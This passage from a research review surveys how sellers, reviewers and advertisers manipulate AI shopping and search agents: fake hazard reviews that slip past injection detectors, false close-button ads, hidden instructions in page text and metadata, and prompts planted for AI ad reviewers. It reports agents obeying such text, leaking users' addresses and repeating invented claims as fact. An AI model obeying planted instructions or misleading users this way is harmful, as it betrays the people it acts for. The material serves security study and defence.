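Sellers can also gain by rewording their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but six of the 24 combinations of product category and model showed significant gains, the largest being 23.6 points. A seller willing to lie might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

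The mock shop had no product pages, so the agents never read any review text. The figures also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Nobody appears to have rerun these experiments on 2026 models.

The closest follow-up also relies mostly on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller can charge after adding one persuasive sentence to a listing. They offered models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added the sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a price premium of *g*, then:

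price-equivalent of the sentence = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2

At equal prices, six of the cues each won at least 95% of trials, so they looked equally strong. But their price-equivalents, the price increases that would cancel their advantage, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, that is about $1.60 for the weakest cue and $21.40 for the strongest. Some of that premium may be reasonable, since a claim that thousands of customers chose a product is useful information if it is true, but the model can't check whether it is.

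### Commands and pressure in listings

Research on listings written to manipulate LLMs goes back at least to Kumar and Lakkaraju in 2024. According to *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), they and several later groups showed the model every candidate product at once and asked it to rank them. This tests whether a listing can manipulate a model that sees it, but not whether the model would see it in a real shop, where the listing must first appear in the search results.

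*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which AI agents searched for restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They claimed false credentials, invented satisfied customers, spread fear about competitors, or gave the customer's agent direct instructions.

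These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the more aggressive instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the instructions often diverted all payments to the business that had planted them.

Every model, including the stronger ones, accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. A business could gain more by replying quickly than by changing its description.

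*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a working copy of an online shop. The researchers placed instructions only in reviews, ratings and product details, where real reviewers and sellers can write. They ran two browser-agent frameworks, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the framework and model.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues used blatant commands disguised as system messages, while Wang and colleagues refined their attacks in pilot runs and found that success depended partly on how well the attacker's goal matched the user's request. Wang and colleagues also counted a wider range of harms, including leaked order details, cancelled orders and distorted ratings. They selected attacks that ran reliably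 in the pilots, which may have raised the rates somewhat.

Attacks that harmed other sellers succeeded most often. Attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time, and the agent usually still completed the shopping task. A user who receives the right product has little reason to suspect that the agent also disclosed their address.

### Fake reviews without instructions

All of those attacks on the copied shop gave the agent instructions. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether fake reviews can redirect an agent without giving it instructions. They invented a company called LocalGems and had it compete in ten kinds of travel service, including diving centres, taxis and cooking classes. For each service, they wrote 50 requests a traveller might make and gave the model one page of reviews and listings to choose from. A quarter of the reviews were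 fake.

The main set of fake reviews described an invented safety hazard at the established companies and recommended LocalGems instead. For comparison, the researchers replaced these with reviews that either gave the model instructions or accused those companies of unethical conduct. The table shows how often the model recommended LocalGems.

| Fake reviews | No filter | Behind ProtectAI's detector | Behind Lakera Guard |
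|---|---|---|---|
| Invented safety hazard | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Instructions to the model | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Invented misconduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

The detectors look for instructions to a model, so they pass most or all of the hazard reviews. Behind a filter, the hazard reviews were therefore 1.7 to 4.4 times as effective as instructions. But Zendel and colleagues calculated the filtered figures by multiplying the unfiltered success rate by the share of reviews that each detector passed. An attacker who posts several reviews needs only some of them to get through. If each of ten reviews containing instructions had an independent 16% chance of passing Lakera Guard, at least one would pass 83% of the time. The hazard reviews' real advantage could therefore be smaller than in the table.

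Zendel and colleagues attribute the result to the models' training to avoid harm, which they say makes a model rule out any company with a reported hazard. The evidence for this is mixed. The misconduct reviews failed, so not every accusation works. When the hazard reviews succeeded, the model had usually ruled out a competitor first, but the AI judge that labelled the answers agreed only moderately with a human on this point.

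However, the hazard worked best only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed it 22.5% of the time. On four of the other five models, reviews that compared LocalGems favourably with a competitor on specific points worked better than the hazard, succeeding 74% to 88% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was most susceptible to fake endorsements from official bodies. General praise for LocalGems succeeded only 6.8% of the time on the three models tested with it. Specific, comparative claims seem to work on most models whether or not they involve safety.

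The attack may need only a few fake reviews. On a page with 120 reviews, four fakes worked in 74% of cases and 32 fakes worked in 78%, though this test covered only one service and two models. Fake upvotes made little difference.

The same approach worked on commercial browser agents reading a live page, with 20 trials per attack. Microsoft Edge's Copilot chose LocalGems every time after reading the hazard reviews and 20% of the time after reading instructions. After reading the hazard reviews, Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%, but neither ever followed the instructions. Brave's assistant chose LocalGems every time under both attacks.

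When the model received pages through a search step, the attack's success depended heavily on the search method. The model recommended LocalGems for 30% to 57% of requests with keyword search and 1% to 31% with embedding search. The method mostly affected whether the model received a page with fake reviews. Once it had, it recommended LocalGems in roughly half to two-thirds of cases with either method.

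These tests don't show how the attack would work on well-known goods. A model has little information about a local taxi firm beyond its reviews. Making a model reject a well-known brand may be harder, given the strong preference for familiar names reported in *Incumbent Advantage*. However, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) describes commercial operators who already plant fake reviews to promote invented brands, and Zendel and colleagues cite its finding that one polluted page can redirect up to 27% of recommendations.

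The researchers also didn't test people. A careful traveller might avoid a diving centre too after reading several reports of faulty equipment. The agent's decision to book with the company recommended in the complaints, without checking it, is less defensible. One of the paper's authors leads a research team at Zenity, which didn't fund the work.

### Shop chatbots that read reviews

Reviews can also reach a visitor through the shop's own chatbot. Many small shops add one by installing a third-party plugin, which collects text from the site and passes it to a commercial LLM. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 such plugins, used on more than 10,000 websites. Fifteen could collect a site's text automatically, and none of those distinguished the shop's own text from text written by customers.

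To find out how often this happens on real sites, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about specific complaints, such as why a named customer disliked a product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

The paper's abstract gives this as about 13% of e-commerce websites, but the sample included only shops with a working chatbot from one plugin. Among the shops that displayed reviews, the share was 36%. Both figures may be too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The researchers planted nothing on the live sites, so the figures measure exposure to customer text rather than successful attacks.

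Seven of the 17 plugins also made attacks more likely to succeed by inserting the collected text as if it were the developer's own instructions, which models learn to prioritise over retrieved text. In controlled tests, injected prompts got chatbots to do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when plugins did not separate the two kinds of text, compared with 0% to 25% when they did.

A planted review can stay in the chatbot's stored site text and affect many visitors. Most of the plugins don't show the shop owner which text the chatbot retrieved, so the owner may see a strange answer without finding the review that caused it. But a shop chatbot seldom needs reviews as much as a shopping agent does. It can answer questions about delivery and returns from the shop's own pages, so the owner could leave reviews out of the stored text.

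### Injection, review fraud or both

A review that contains instructions for AI agents is prompt injection, and it is also review fraud if the writer invented their experience of the product. The LocalGems reviews are only fraud, because an agent misled by them is still performing the user's task of finding a good company.

The distinction matters because the two problems require different checks, and a shop would need both. An injection detector examines the text of one review at a time, so it can't determine whether the diving equipment really failed. A platform's fraud team looks for fake accounts, so it could miss an instruction in a review by a real customer with a normal purchase history.

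The platform is best placed to catch fake reviews. Zendel and colleagues cite earlier research on Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour identified suspicious reviews much better than their wording did. A platform can see when accounts were active and which other products they reviewed, while an agent usually sees only a username, a date and the text. But the small shops in Kaya and colleagues' study probably have no fraud team and may have too few reviews for such patterns to show.

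Developers can make an agent harder to persuade. Zendel and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts behind it looked alike. The model then had to find independent support before ruling out a company. With this instruction, LocalGems' success rate across three models fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the hazard in nearly every answer but rarely acted on it.

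They tested the instruction only on the hazard reviews, against an attacker who didn't adapt to it. A real attacker could spread the claim across more sites and vary the wording. The rule also delays genuine warnings, because nobody else has yet confirmed the first customer's report of a dangerous product. If an agent waits for a second report of a faulty car seat, a parent may buy one in the meantime.

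## Advertisements and sponsored results

An advertiser can pay to appear on pages where reviewers and sellers can't post, such as a newspaper article with no comment section. An agent that opens the article may then receive a stranger's text along with the newspaper's own.

### From the advertiser to the page

Most banners and similar advertisements reach a page through an advertising network, a company that sells space on many sites.

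| Step | What happens | What the advertiser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | The advertiser uploads the advertisement itself, known as the creative | Text, images, image descriptions and link, within the network's formats |
| Review | The network checks the creative and often the page behind it | Only the material under review |
| Auction | A visitor opens a page, and the network sells the space in a fraction of a second | The bid, the budget, and the choice of sites, subjects or audiences |
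| Frame | The browser loads the winning creative, usually in a frame from another origin | The frame's content, but nothing around it |
| Landing page | A click opens the page behind the advertisement | Usually everything, since most advertisers own the page |

The frame is often sandboxed, so the browser limits what code inside it can do. For example, the browser may stop the code from redirecting the whole tab before the visitor clicks.

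An attacker can buy advertising space on a well-known site straight away, without needing a high search ranking or an old forum thread. Targeting also leaves less to chance, since the attacker can choose pages that compare headphones. But a browser agent looks much like its user to the advertising network, so the attacker pays to reach people too. If a thousand views cost $2 and one view in 500 came from an agent that reads the advertisement, each view by such an agent would cost $1. Paying by the click could be cheaper, because people would ignore text written for agents. However, networks tend to favour advertisements that people click, so an advertisement written for agents might lose many auctions.

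The advertisement's reachability has three factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

Pr[agent reads the advertisement] = Pr[it passes review] × Pr[it wins the space] × Pr[the content of that space reaches the model]

A bigger budget raises only the second factor. The third depends on the agent's software and the kind of advertisement. Search engines and marketplaces usually place sponsored results directly in their own pages, so an agent that ignores frames can still read them. Each result has room for only a few short lines, however, and an agent that gets its results from a search service instead of the visible page may not receive the sponsored ones.

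### Agents that don't read frames

The browser tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, described earlier, show which agents a framed advertisement could address at all in early 2026.

| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads text further down that frame | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its Auto Browse feature |
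| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | – | Only after permission to enter Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo | No | – | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | – | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | – | No |

Most of the products that ignored frames couldn't act on a page. The four that read frames could also type, so an injection could do more damage in those products.

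Atlas Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome seemed to receive frames from other origins only as images. If so, an advertiser whose ad loads in such a frame would have to put malicious instructions in visible text, because hidden labels for screen readers wouldn't reach the model.

Firefox's software leaves frames out. Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included framed text in early trials but not in the final tests, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that its model had learned to omit the text. An attacker might be able to get around a learned restriction.

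The closest test to a malicious advertisement is the one in which the researchers used a frame in Atlas to steal data from the surrounding page. But in their basic test of whether agents obey a page, the user had asked the agent to do what the page instructed, and only Atlas complied. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study therefore shows what a framed advertisement could reach, but not how often an agent would obey one during an ordinary task.

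### AdInject

In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an advertiser could get an agent to click an ad. Their attacker was weaker than those in earlier pop-up studies. It knew nothing about the agent's model or the user's request, and could supply only text, images and a link.

The researchers used 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of mock websites, and 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. In their advertisement, they claimed that it was blocking content the agent needed and offered a button to close it. The button was actually the advertisement's link, and they counted any click on it as a successful attack. The ranges in the table cover different page representations.

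| Model | VisualWebArena | OSWorld, browser settings | OSWorld, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–94% | 80–86% | 78–96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38–67% | 47–67% | 36–45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31–67% | 67–84% | 41–44% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not tested | 22% | 24% |

A more elaborate GPT-4o agent, which explores several possible paths through a task, clicked the ad on 76% of its paths. The abstract reports success rates above 60% "in most scenarios", and 17 of the 30 combinations exceeded that rate. These included all ten combinations that used GPT-4o but only seven of the 20 that used other models.

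An advertisement's wording made a large difference to whether agents clicked it. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement or one that ordered them to abandon their instructions. GPT-4o clicked a false virus warning in 21% of its tasks, and Claude did in 1%. The agents clicked the close button because it seemed to help with the user's task, so this was closer to deception than to injection, and a person might well click it too. In the experiment, the click only closed the advertisement, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the advertisement.

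The attacker can also use the host page to guess what visitors want. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a screenshot and the accessibility tree of a site's homepage and asked for ten likely user tasks. GPT-4o then rewrote the advertisement to mention them. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack's success rate rose from 38% to 64% when the agent used only the accessibility tree, and from 67% to 77% when it also had a screenshot. Against GPT-4o, the rates were already high enough to leave less room for an increase, and they rose by 6 points and 1 point, respectively. The attacker has to choose a site but needs no information about individual users.

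Larger pop-ups worked better, up to a point. When GPT-4o worked from screenshots with numbered elements, a pop-up covering 8% of the screen succeeded in 94% of tasks, while a pop-up half that size succeeded in 38%. A banner succeeded in 77%. General warnings about distractions or advertisements hardly helped. A warning that named the button cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 94% to 57% when the researchers put it next to the user's request, but only to 89% when they put it in the developer's instructions.

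Wang and colleagues simulated the delivery by having their server control the browser and write the advertisement directly into the page. The advertisement therefore didn't have to pass a review, win an auction or reach the agent from inside a frame. If it had been in a real frame, four of the eight configurations that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested wouldn't have received it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a network might reject the advertisement. They also didn't test a landing page, because they thought misleading the agent there would be easier than getting the first click.

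### Newer models and what follows a click

Later results cast some doubt on that assumption. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on nine simulated websites against an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. In one type of attack, a promoted card or corner advertisement offered the agent a shortcut or an assistant. Clicking it led to another page on the same site, where more planted text was meant to get the agent to do something harmful, such as change an account setting. An attack counted as successful only if its effect was still in place at the end of the run.

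| Model | Clicked the advertisement | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0% |

Across all eight models tested, agents clicked in 34.6% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked most often but usually avoided the harm. A click rate like AdInject's can therefore greatly overstate the damage. However, these agents couldn't leave the site, so the attacker never had the full control that a landing page gives.

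AdInject's figures no longer describe the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in this test. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also clicked few pop-ups that demanded a verification step or security check, a trick similar to the false close button. But not all newer models are safer. GLM-5V-Turbo, released in 2026, did worse than GPT-4o.

The zeros also don't prove that the models are immune. Huang and colleagues divided each model's 900 runs among five types of attack, so only some of the runs tested advertisements. When they added the malicious text to the user's own request instead, the attack succeeded in 32.5% of runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model has better reason to obey text in the user's request, but the result shows that a model that resists malicious advertisements can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

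### Ordinary advertisements

An advertisement can also influence an agent without any trick. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner and sponsored listings, and ran four agents on ten tasks, ten times per task. The table shows clicks over each agent's 100 runs.

| Agent | Banner clicks | Sponsored-listing clicks |
|---|---|---|
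| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 47 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 |

GPT-4o made 56 of its 84 completed bookings through the banner. The banner offered a discounted romantic stay in Paris, and most of the tasks asked for a romantic holiday, a Valentine's trip or a hotel in Paris. The advertised hotel also appeared in the ordinary listings. In many cases, agents may therefore have clicked the banner because the offer suited the request, not because they prefer advertisements. When the user asked for something cheap, the models chose another hotel, at €139 a night, at least 90% of the time.

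These results, together with the coffee advertisement that got no clicks, suggest that relevance matters more than whether something is an advertisement. Targeting is therefore valuable to both honest and dishonest advertisers. A "Sponsored" tag made little difference in the purchasing experiments described earlier.

Agents may also miss an advertisement on a page they have opened. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found that agents working from a page's elements read from top to bottom and stopped at the first element that met their needs. They rarely reached content further down unless the prompt told them to scroll, and they noticed moving banners only by accident. When Stöckl and Nitu moved their banner's text into an image, clicks fell from 59 to 27 for Claude and from 59 to 18 for GPT-4o, but rose from 29 to 47 for Gemini. All of these agents ran on models from early 2025 or earlier, so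 the counts are a poor guide to current products.

### Instructions for the reviewer

An attacker can also target the AI system that decides whether to accept an advertisement. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page that it had first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military" glasses with a false discount and invented comments, then sent buyers to an online shop. Its code contained 24 attempts to instruct an AI reviewer, most of them hidden from human visitors. The attacker told the reviewer to approve the advertisement and claimed that a compliance team had already checked it.

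If an ad network uses an LLM to check landing pages, the LLM has to read an attacker's landing page, so exposure is close to certain even without a search ranking or a winning bid. One wrong approval could then put the advertisement on many reputable sites. An advertiser may also get past a reviewer without injection, by cloaking the landing page.

The page is good evidence that somebody tried to bypass an advertisement checker, but not that the attempt worked. Although Unit 42 calls the case a bypass in a heading, it says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed checker.

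None of the experiments above sent an injection through a live advertising network. Wang, Huang, Stöckl and their colleagues all used simulated advertisements, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own test pages. AdInject's wording would probably have the most trouble passing the network's review, because false close buttons have tricked people for years and reviewers have good reason to look for them. A relevant offer with a misleading landing page would be harder to reject on sight.

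### Advertisements inside tool results

Some advertisements now reach agents without a web page. Many agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a service return text directly to the model. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned advertisements in response to test queries.

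The third factor in the formula is close to 1 here, because the advertisement arrives with the results that the agent requested. The servers also match advertisements well to the purpose of a query. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same advertisements, but many changed when they altered only its purpose, for example by asking where to buy something.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of their links hid the destination. Even when an advertisement has a label, the user sees it only if the model includes it in the answer. By contrast, ChatGPT shows its own advertisements below the answer, separate from the generated text, according to an audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite.

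The study measured advertising and disclosure but did not measure planted instructions. On about half of the 226 servers, the operator had inserted the advertisements. An operator already controls everything its server returns, so it could attack agents without using advertisements. An outside advertiser would gain more from the 173 advertising networks the study found targeting agents, because those could carry its text into an honest operator's results. Only ten servers mentioned one of these networks in their metadata, so few seem to use them so far.

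## Hidden text and metadata in AI search answers

Most of the instructions on the scam page that Unit 42 described were invisible to human visitors. Hidden text lets a page's owner address a model without changing what visitors see. Businesses can also use it to promote themselves in AI search, where a model reads about several competitors and recommends one.

### Where text can hide

The table lists common ways to hide text from visitors while keeping it readable to a model. None of them works on an agent that relies only on screenshots.

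| Method | Page representations that carry it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is transparent, tiny or the same colour as the background | Extracted text, HTML, accessibility tree | Owners, and contributors only if the platform lets them style text |
| Text positioned off the screen | Extracted text, HTML, usually the accessibility tree | Owners |
| Elements that the browser doesn't display | HTML, and extracted text if the tool works from the source code | Owners |
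| Comments in the code | HTML | Owners |
| Metadata, such as the page's description | HTML, search snippets, some extracted text | Owners, and contributors whose titles or descriptions the platform copies |
| Structured data, such as JSON-LD | HTML | Owners, and sellers or reviewers whose text the platform copies |
| Image descriptions and link titles | HTML, accessibility tree, some extracted text | Owners, and contributors where the platform offers the field |
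| Labels for screen readers | HTML, accessibility tree | Owners, and advertisers inside a frame |
| Characters that take up no space | Any form that contains text | Anyone who can post, unless the platform removes them |

The middle column varies by tool. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's page-fetching tool returned metadata for 101 of 110 pages, image descriptions for 96 and link titles for 44, but no code comments or screen-reader labels. The researchers hadn't written the pages, so they couldn't confirm that the tool had removed anything. However, comments are so common in web code that it probably removed some.

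Models may also follow hidden text more often in some parts of a page than in others. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, hid instructions in eight places and gave two open models both the HTML and the visible text of each page. Llama 4 Scout followed the instructions on 41 of 140 pages, and Gemma 9B on 22. Of these 63 successes, 23 came from page descriptions, 19 from code comments, 19 from transparent text and two from hidden scripts. The other four places, which included image descriptions and screen-reader labels, produced none. Browsers usually treat transparent text as visible, so the models probably received it twice, which may have made them more likely to follow it.

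### Hidden instructions and hidden praise

Hidden praise, such as invented customer reviews, is deception rather than prompt injection, because it gives the model false evidence and leaves it to draw the conclusion. Prompt injection requires a hidden instruction, such as one to rate a product well.

The Guardian tested hidden text on ChatGPT's search feature in December 2024. Its testers built a fake product page for a camera, gave ChatGPT the address and asked about the product. ChatGPT gave a normal answer for a control page without hidden text. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*, a hidden instruction to review the product favourably made the answer entirely positive, even when the visible reviews were negative. Hidden fake reviews with no instruction also produced a positive answer.

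The testers supplied the page's address, so they measured whether the attack works once ChatGPT reads the page, not whether a search would lead ChatGPT to it. Search Engine Journal suggests that Bing, which supplied many of ChatGPT's results, would probably exclude pages with hidden text. However, Tenable (2025) got around this kind of check by cloaking its page. OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* reports that OpenAI knew about the weakness and was working on it.

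Others had tried hidden text before the Guardian. In March 2023, a computer science professor used it to get a chatbot to call him a time travel expert. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, later added white text and coded instructions to his own website, asking AI models to portray him favourably. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that chatbots began praising him within days, though he couldn't rule out coincidence. He also included a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, since a chatbot that repeated it would almost certainly have read the hidden text.

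### Pages that promote themselves

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) measured how much a page could gain from hidden text. They published 50 pages about invented products and news on their own domain, some with instructions hidden in tiny white text. They then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search the domain and recommend something.

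Bing recommended a camera with a hidden instruction 2.5 times as often as a similar camera without one. Bing had recommended both cameras every time before the attack, so the instruction worked by reducing recommendations of the competitor. In a comparison with real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the instruction raised the recommendation rate for invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%. The real cameras' rate was 57.9%.

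Explicit instructions worked best on the search engines, but sometimes the researchers only had to greet Bing by name and praise the product. Text that closely matched the wording of the user's request was also more effective.

An instruction on one page could also promote a different site. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% for direct attacks. In 80% of the cases where it worked, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, so a user would have had trouble tracing the recommendation to its source. The attack worked best when the attacker's page came last in the search results, whereas Xiao and Yu found that false claims did better when they came first.

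Hidden instructions create a prisoner's dilemma for sellers, who could all end up worse off if every seller used them. When four products competed, each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But as more sellers attacked, the search engines recommended all the products less often. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained instructions.

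The researchers' pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so they named the domain in their requests. They ran one test without naming it, using a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked near the top in searches for the laboratory's name. The footnote claimed that GitHub was the only reliable source about the laboratory's work. Bing and Perplexity both repeated the claim and often didn't cite the laboratory's main website. This shows that such text can affect answers based on an ordinary search, but the query was rare and few pages competed for it.

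Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used manufacturers' real pages, with eight products in each of 50 categories. They took the product that a model ranked lowest and had another AI write and refine an instruction to add to its page. A product scored 8 if the model mentioned it first and 1 if it came last. If *S* is the average score before the attack and *S*′ the average score after it, then:

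share of the possible gain = (*S*′ − *S*) ÷ (8 − *S*)

A product that rises from 2 to 7, for example, gets five of the six points available, or 83%.

| Model | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

Only the Sonar test used a commercial system that fetched pages from the web. Pfrommer and colleagues hosted altered copies of the pages, gave Sonar the URLs and reused the instructions they had developed against GPT-4 Turbo. They repeated each instruction 15 times in the page's text, where a visitor might have seen it, and noted that a site's owner could hide it. The study tested self-promotion by injection, but not whether hidden text works as well as visible text.

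### Newer models

Those systems ran on models from 2024 or earlier. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), hidden instructions almost never worked on 13 newer models. The researchers asked the models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the top search results with planted pages. They counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

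| What the attacker planted | Results replaced | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1 | 0.3% |
| Hidden facts | 1 | 2.4% |
| A claim in the search snippet only | 1 | 1.2% |
| A visible page posing as an institution | 1 | 14.2% |
| Visible pages that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% |
| Visible pages that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions succeeded only twice, once on each of two Gemini models. Hidden facts succeeded slightly more often, but more than half of their successes were on Gemini 3 Flash, and they never worked on eight models. The last two rows involved three planted pages, so the page posing as an institution is a fairer comparison. It succeeded about six times as often as hidden facts, perhaps because it also had a convincing source name and a supporting snippet.

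Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test of consumer AI assistants. The testers wrote a page about invented earbuds and gave each assistant its own copy at a secret address, so the server log showed which assistants had fetched the page. They added off-screen text telling AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and to include a unique tag in the answer. In the visible text, they claimed without evidence that the battery failed after about three months.

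Nine assistants fetched the page, and only Mistral obeyed the hidden instruction. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about it. Eight assistants answered from the page and repeated the battery claim, four of them as fact. Perplexity said it couldn't retrieve the page, but its suggested follow-up questions quoted the claim.

The testers ran all but one of the assistants only once. They also deliberately made the instruction obvious, so a subtler one might have worked better. ChatGPT never fetched its copy, so the test doesn't show whether it would still behave as it did when the Guardian tested it.

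### An attacker with twenty attempts

Chen and colleagues used fixed attack texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them. Caville and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 against an AI attacker that could revise its text up to 20 times, seeing the model's answer after each attempt. They asked each model for the best restaurants, hotels or tour operators in a named city and saved the pages it found. The attacker then edited one page, with everything else unchanged, to promote a real business that the model had usually left out of its original list.

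The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. It never did so in 160 runs with the unaltered pages. To compare claims with instructions, the researchers used a measure of how far the business moved:

rank gain = (original rank − best rank reached) ÷ (length of the list − 1), with a maximum of 1

A business missing from a top-five list counts as sixth. Moving it to fourth gives a gain of 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, and moving it to first gives the maximum gain. In the table, the hidden text is in image descriptions and link titles.

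| Planted text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible claims | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Visible instructions | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Hidden claims | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Claims worked better than instructions in every comparison, whether or not the text was visible. Each figure comes from four to six trials, so the values are rough. Claims in the page's metadata also did well, putting the business first in 9 of 16 trials.

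In one trial, the attacker edited a tour operator's own website. Vague praise in the link titles got the operator only an honourable mention. The attacker then invented specific review counts and a ranking, similar to the evidence Sonnet had cited for competitors, and the operator rose to second place. Sonnet attributed the figures to the business at that point, but stated them as fact when the operator reached first place.

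The extra attempts probably explain much of the difference from Chen and colleagues' results. In the main tests on Sonnet 5, no attack worked on the first attempt, but 26% worked within 20 attempts. A site's owner could test versions in the same way and publish only the one that succeeded, though it might not keep working. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with the same set of pages, the business came first in 94% of runs on Haiku but only 58% on Sonnet. They didn't test what happens when a live search returns different pages.

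### Hidden text on a live site

In most of these tests, the researchers either supplied the page or controlled the search. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) instead waited for automated visitors to find his website. For 11 days in April 2026, he included one of three instructions on its pages in white text one pixel high. All three were instructions for AI agents to send his server a request containing a code and the agent's name.

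He logged 48 outside requests. Eleven contained the code, and none of those also contained a real name. Most of the 11 came from crawlers identifying themselves as OpenAI's GPTBot and Baidu's Baiduspider.

Monperrus says that these crawlers executed the instructions, but crawlers also collect web addresses from the pages they read and visit them later, which needs no language model. Monperrus explains the visits from ByteDance's crawler this way. GPTBot left the name blank or sent the placeholder from the page, as a program copying an address would. OpenAI also uses GPTBot to gather training data, so its requests are weak evidence of what ChatGPT would tell a user.

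The test does show that crawlers visit pages with hidden text and that hosting providers can act against such text. The test ended when an unknown person reported the text to Monperrus's hosting provider as a policy violation.

### A page that looks harmless only to the model

An attacker can also hide text from the model and show it to the human. Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, did this with a custom font. A font file defines the shape the browser draws for each character, so a page can contain meaningless letters that appear on screen as readable sentences.

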